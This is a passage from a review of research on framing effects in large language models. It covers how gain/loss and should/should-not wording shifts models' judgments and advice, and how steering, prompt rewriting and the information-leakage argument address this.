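These comparisons do not separate the effect of the training from the effect of the longer thinking that comes with it. Kraishan's tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 isolate thinking by varying it within the same model. Thinking alone brought no improvement, but those tests used judgment calls instead of gambles.

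Older research looked at instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests instead of just continuing a text. According to Kraishan's summary, Itzhak and colleagues found in 2024 that this training can introduce biases that the original model lacked. Hagendorff and colleagues reported in 2023 that some intuitive errors of earlier GPT models weakened or disappeared in ChatGPT. Training after the first stage can evidently add or reduce biases, but these general findings do not show how it affects framing effects.

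### Correcting the model from the inside

Some researchers try to correct a model while it runs. Each layer of a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. If a bias corresponds to a particular direction in these numbers, subtracting that direction might reduce the bias without retraining.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, tried to correct bias in Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B by changing the models' hidden states. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they advised trusting mental shortcuts or doubting them. The average difference between the resulting hidden states gave a direction *v*. They then subtracted α*v* from each hidden state as the model answered, where α sets the strength of the correction.

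For biases of judgment and decision, this reduced the share of biased answers by 27.9%, averaged over the two models. Framing is only one of the 30 biases in that category, and the test had 100 questions in all, so the reduction in framing sensitivity could be quite different. Average scores across 25 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and other abilities fell by less than 1 percentage point for Llama, but by 19 points for Qwen with the judgment correction.

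The learned directions worked only 1.6% better than random ones, so the method may reduce bias mainly by disturbing the model's usual processing rather than by removing a specific representation of the bias.

Huang and colleagues also tried an instruction to decide based only on objective facts and expected outcomes, this time with GPT-4o-mini as well. The share of framing answers that matched the control answer rose from 17.7% to 24.3%. But across all the judgment biases, the instruction lowered the share of matching answers by 4.4 percentage points.

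Hwang and colleagues built a more targeted correction called VALIGN. They asked each model what values guide its decisions and recorded the hidden state as a direction *w*. They then compared hidden states for framed and unframed scenarios to find the four directions along which the states changed most when a scenario became more vivid or stressed short-term or long-term consequences. When the model makes a decision, VALIGN adds *w* to its hidden state and removes the part along those four directions. It also adds an instruction to step back from the presentation and rely on core values.

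The table shows how often framing changed a model's decision, and how much this rate fell with VALIGN and with a general instruction of the same kind used alone.

| Model | Changed decisions, no correction | Reduction, instruction alone (points) | Reduction, VALIGN (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.6% | 7.8 | 15.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 21.9% | 0.9 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.3% | 10.3 | 11.2 |

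For Qwen, the instruction alone achieved nearly the whole reduction. This is useful because anyone can add an instruction, while users of commercial chatbots lack the access needed to change hidden states. The instruction worked when Hwang and colleagues put it in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, but did little or even backfired when they put it next to the question.

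Many of the changed decisions had little to do with framing. Paraphrasing a scenario was enough to change 18% to 23% of Llama's decisions, depending on the set of scenarios. With VALIGN, framing changed about 13%, below that baseline, so the method probably made Llama's answers steadier in general. Some of the rewritten scenarios also differed in more than wording. One replaced "a post with harmful ideology" with "a contested idea raising an open debate", and a reader could reasonably decide differently about the two.

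Applying only part of the correction can make the framing effect larger. When Hwang and colleagues left out the step that removes the four directions, Llama changed 45.6% of its decisions under short-term and long-term frames, compared with 30.2% without any correction. They derived those directions from frames about time and vividness and did not test gain and loss wording, so VALIGN may not work for it.

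## Judgments, advice and ways to make them consistent

People often ask chatbots for judgments or advice rather than a choice between gambles. A manager may ask how good a supplier is, or a patient whether to accept a treatment. The wording of these questions can also affect a model's answer, but some remedies only require changing the prompt.

### One thing, two descriptions

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) ran a large early test of attribute framing, where only the label on one property changes. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, they gave 20 models 1,000 pairs of management problems. One version of each problem gave a percentage for a favorable measure, such as 80% of a supplier's orders arriving on time, and the other gave the remainder for the opposite measure, such as 20% arriving late. The models gave their evaluations on a 7-point scale.

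The score for each pair was the difference between the two ratings divided by the larger one. If a rating fell from 5 under the positive description to 3 under the negative one, the score was (5 − 3)/5 = 0.4. The average across the 20 models was 0.41, with 0.48 for GPT-4o and 0.38 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Random answers scored 0.01. The formula gives more weight to changes at the low end of the scale, since a fall from 2 to 1 scores 0.5 and a fall from 7 to 6 scores 0.14.

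The effect appeared even though the models could reason freely before choosing a rating. It ran in the same direction as in people, whereas Kraishan found a reversed effect in newer models. That reversal may come from Kraishan's scenarios, since Kraishan used five framing scenarios and Malberg and colleagues used 200, but the two studies also tested different models.

### "Should" and "should not"

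Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, tested moral judgments by adding "not" to proposals. In one of their 14 dilemmas, a repairman cannot afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has the chance to rob a store. Sixteen models had to agree or disagree with either the proposal that he should rob the store or the proposal that he should not. A model that agrees with the first proposal ought to disagree with the second.

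Elkins and Chun ran each version 30 times. They counted both agreement with "should" and disagreement with "should not" as support for the action.

| Models | Support when asked "should" | Support when asked "should not" |
|---|---|---|
| Four small open models | 24% | 77% |
| Eight US commercial models | 25% | 34% |
| Four Chinese models | 37% | 21% |

The small models disagreed with about three quarters of the proposals in both versions, which makes them seem to reverse their judgments completely. Support of 77% under "should not" means that they agreed with that proposal only 23% of the time. On the robbery, the US models' support rose from 40% to 98%.

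These figures overstate how much the models' views changed. Two people read 198 of the responses, including 102 that had been counted as supporting the action. In 39 of those 102, the response as a whole did not support it, usually because the explanation opposed it. The models had to decide before explaining, which may account for these mismatches. In the readers' coding, support across all models was 34% under "should" and 26% under "should not". This difference is much smaller than in the original count, though opposite shifts in different models may partly cancel out.

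Elkins and Chun measured the largest difference in a model's support across four wordings, two of which also mentioned a goal such as saving the daughter. The difference was 0.18 for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, and 0.71 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Reasoning seemed to reduce it, from 0.47 to 0.20 for Grok 4.1, but the confidence intervals overlap and this is a single pair of models. If the improvement is real, it complicates the idea that reasoning helps mainly when a calculation can settle the question. Reasoning may also help a model keep track of the word "not".

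*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports a similar tendency to answer "no". A model with this bias might answer "no" to both "Should I report my colleague?" and "Should I keep quiet about my colleague?", giving opposite advice. Most of the models tested showed the bias, but the 474 people in the same experiment did not. The bias also appeared in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit. The models had a separate bias toward inaction, which was weaker in people.

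Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports that their first experiment used GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. The researchers later compared versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version showed both biases, while the version with only initial training showed neither. Chatbot training is therefore a likely source of the biases, at least for Llama. Maier told Dolan that the team had not studied whether biased advice sways the people who receive it.

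When a model answers "no" to a yes-or-no question, it may be influenced by the verdict, the word itself or the word's position, which is usually second in the list of answers. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, varied these separately in 1.35 million trials with ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models. The largest apparent biases came almost entirely from the word and its position. Several of the newest models looked consistent when the question was reversed, but this hid a lean toward a particular verdict. Asking for reasoning changed these effects but did not remove them.

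Huang also let the models state their decisions in free text, which a second model then classified. These classifications agreed well with the models' answers on a graded scale (median correlation 0.87). Users may therefore learn more about a model's judgment by letting it answer in its own words than by requiring a yes or no.

### Advice on high-stakes decisions

Zhang, Cui and colleagues tested gain and loss wording in requests for advice in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (October 2026). They wrote 240 scenarios, 60 each about health, finance, education or careers, and legal or consumer rights. In one, the user is considering putting $8,000 of their $20,000 savings into a friend's startup. The gain version gives a 60% chance that this will lead to a positive financial outcome, and the loss version gives a 40% chance that it will not. Both end with "What should I do?"

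Each scenario appeared with four chances of success (20%, 40%, 60% and 80%) and in three versions (the two frames and a neutral one), making 2,880 prompts. Seven models answered each prompt separately at temperature zero. They recommended "yes", "no" or "uncertain", and rated the risk of the action from 1 to 5.

For each combination *i* of scenario, probability and model, Zhang and colleagues compared the recommendation under the gain frame, *y*ᵢ(gain), with the one under the loss frame, *y*ᵢ(loss):

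- Category change: *C*ᵢ = 1 if *y*ᵢ(gain) ≠ *y*ᵢ(loss), and 0 otherwise.
- Direct reversal: *R*ᵢ = 1 if one recommendation is "yes" and the other is "no", and 0 otherwise.

The rates are the averages of *C* and *R*. Of 6,644 combinations with valid answers in all three versions, 2,153 changed category (32.4%), but only 42 reversed directly (0.63%).

Most changes were away from taking the action under the loss frame. In 1,301 cases, the model answered "uncertain" under the gain frame and "no" under the loss frame. In another 681, its answer changed from "yes" to "uncertain". Together, these 1,982 cases make up 92% of all changes. Apart from the 42 reversals, only 129 changes were toward taking the action. Random variation would have produced a more even split.

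The loss frame also raised the average risk rating by 0.29 points. The increase was largest, at 0.54 points, when the chance of success was 20%, and it was only 0.11 points when the chance was 80%. Three people who compared 140 pairs of responses without knowing which frame each came from also found that the loss-frame responses presented the action as riskier and gave more direct guidance.

| Model | Recommendation changed | Direct reversal | Increase in risk rating under loss frame |
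|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% | 1.98% | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 1.47% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.21% | 0.14 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% | 0.21% | 0.45 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.43% | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0.00% | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 0.11% | 0.12 |

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are reasoning models, but they changed their advice about as often as the average. This fits the earlier results on judgment calls. The startup prompt gives a probability of success but not how much the user would gain or lose, so a model cannot calculate an expected value.

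Zhang and colleagues rewrote 32 scenarios in a more conversational style and ran each prompt three times with GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to measure how often answers to the same prompt changed. Answers differed in 7.1% of comparisons between runs of the same prompt and in 34.3% of comparisons between frames, so most of the changes came from the frame. But the models ran at temperature zero, where repeated answers vary little. A user whose chatbot runs at a higher temperature would probably see more disagreement even without a change of frame.

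The ranking of models is less certain than the overall effect. With the conversational prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its advice in 14.1% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 32.0%, the reverse of their order in the table. Each figure comes from only 32 scenarios, but the reversal is a reason not to choose between models based on one benchmark.

### Stating both chances

Zhang and colleagues tried two remedies on the conversational prompts. Probability canonicalization rewrites the prompt to state both the chance of success and the chance of failure. Frame-robust prompting keeps the user's wording and adds an instruction to account for framing. The table shows both, adapted to the startup example.

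| Version | What the model reads about the investment |
|---|---|
| Gain frame | A 60% chance that it will lead to a positive outcome |
| Loss frame | A 40% chance that it will not lead to a positive outcome |
| Canonicalization | The chance of a positive outcome is 60%, and the chance of no positive outcome is 40% |
| Frame-robust prompting | Either original frame, after an instruction to work out both chances, ignore whether the wording is positive or negative, and mention any missing information |

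Zhang and colleagues paired repeated runs one to one and found that 34.2% of recommendations changed between frames when no remedy was used. Frame-robust prompting reduced this to 22.8%, and canonicalization reduced it to 6.7%. Canonicalization also removed the difference in risk ratings, while frame-robust prompting removed a little over half of it.

Canonicalization succeeds partly because it removes the difference between the prompts, so its success does not show that the model has become less sensitive to wording. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the gain and loss versions become the same sentence. If the rest of the prompt is also the same, the model is answering one prompt twice, and the remaining 6.7% is ordinary same-frame disagreement. The new sentence also mentions success first, and putting failure first might lead to different advice. The test of the instruction was harder because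 the model still saw two different prompts.

Canonicalization is still useful in practice. An advice service could automatically rewrite its users' questions so that two people facing the same odds would usually get the same recommendation. Unlike changes made inside the model, this works with any commercial chatbot. It also adds much less to the prompt than the information cards in Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment, which introduced new facts about the options. DeKay's results suggest that complete descriptions also reduce framing effects in people.

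In *DeFrame*, Lim, Kim and Whang (2026) have the model answer a question and then rewrite the question in the opposite frame. The model compares the two versions, writes a short guideline for answering both fairly, and then revises its first answer. This takes four calls to the model per question.

DeFrame, a method from Lim and colleagues, reduces social bias, including bias that depends on wording. For instance, a model may respond differently to the stereotype that men are more rational than women and to the claim that women are more emotional than men. On a set of questions about such stereotypes, the method reduced the difference in bias between positive and negative wordings by 92% on average across eight small open models. The correct answer to all these questions was "unknown", so a model could become consistent by withholding judgment. Withholding judgment would be much less helpful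 to someone who has to decide about an investment, and the study did not test advice about probabilities.

### When a change of advice is reasonable

Consistent advice can still be useless or wrong. A model that always answers "uncertain" is consistent but unhelpful, and a model can recommend the same bad investment under both frames. Zhang and colleagues measured only consistency because most of their scenarios do not include enough about the user's goals to determine a correct answer.

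Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, question whether developers should try to remove such biases at all. They point out that a physician may describe a treatment positively because the alternatives are worse, in which case a patient who responds to the positive description is responding to real information about the options.

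The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie use the term "information leakage" for what a listener can learn from a speaker's choice between logically equivalent descriptions. In *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (2006), they argue that a framing effect is irrational only if the listener can learn nothing relevant from that choice. For example, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain that "75% lean" may suggest that ground beef is usually less lean than that, while "25% fat" may suggest that it is usually less fatty.

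The argument follows from Bayes' rule, as Sher and McKenzie show in *Framing Effects and Rationality*. Suppose that half of all users are especially worried about losing money. Worried users mention the chance of failure, rather than success, 60% of the time, and other users do so 20% of the time. Among users who mention failure, the share who are worried is then 0.30/(0.30 + 0.10) = 75%. Among those who mention success, it is 0.20/(0.20 + 0.40) = 33%. These numbers are invented, but mentioning failure is evidence of worry whenever worried users are more likely than others to mention it.

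So an adviser who hears "a 40% chance that it will not work" has some reason to be more careful. Changing the answer from "yes" to "uncertain" could be sensible, especially if the adviser also asks how much the user can afford to lose. Sher and McKenzie think the evidence for leakage is strong in attribute framing but less clear in choices between a sure option and a gamble. The startup question is closer to attribute framing because it describes a single action by its chance of success or failure.

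This excuse has limits. If the user copied the 40% from a brochure or a form, the wording reveals little about the user because someone else chose it. If the user has already described their savings, goals and attitude to risk, the frame adds little information. Leakage also cannot justify a model changing its answer because "no" moved to a different place in a list of options, or habitually answering "no" to both versions of a moral question. And if a model changes its advice because it has inferred that the user is worried, it should say so, so that the user can correct it.

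When the framing of a question hints at what concerns the user, rewriting the question in a standard form (canonicalization) removes that hint along with the frame. An advice service could reduce this loss by asking users directly what concerns them most and adding the answer to the rewritten question.

### Checking a model's advice

A user can run a small framing test before relying on an answer:

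1. Write the question twice with the same facts, once with the chance of success and once with the chance of failure. For a moral question, ask once whether to act and once whether to refrain.
2. Put each version in a new conversation, with any memory feature turned off.
3. Run each version about five times. Let the model explain itself before it recommends anything, and allow it to be uncertain.
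4. Compare the recommendations within each version first, then between the two versions.

If the answers vary a lot within one version, the model has no settled recommendation, and a single reply means little. If they agree within each version but differ between the two, the wording is probably responsible. Five runs of each version can reveal only a large effect. If a model chose between "yes" and "no" by coin toss, it would answer "yes" every time to one version and "no" every time to the other in only about one test in 500. But the number of "yes" answers would differ by two or more between the versions in about a third of tests.

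When the versions disagree, the user can state the chances of success and failure in one question, add what each outcome would mean for them, and ask again. Elkins and Chun suggest that software could ask in both forms automatically and flag any disagreement, but they have not tested this. The advice can still be poor when the versions agree. In the startup example, both versions depend on the 60% figure being right, so the user should still ask where it came from.
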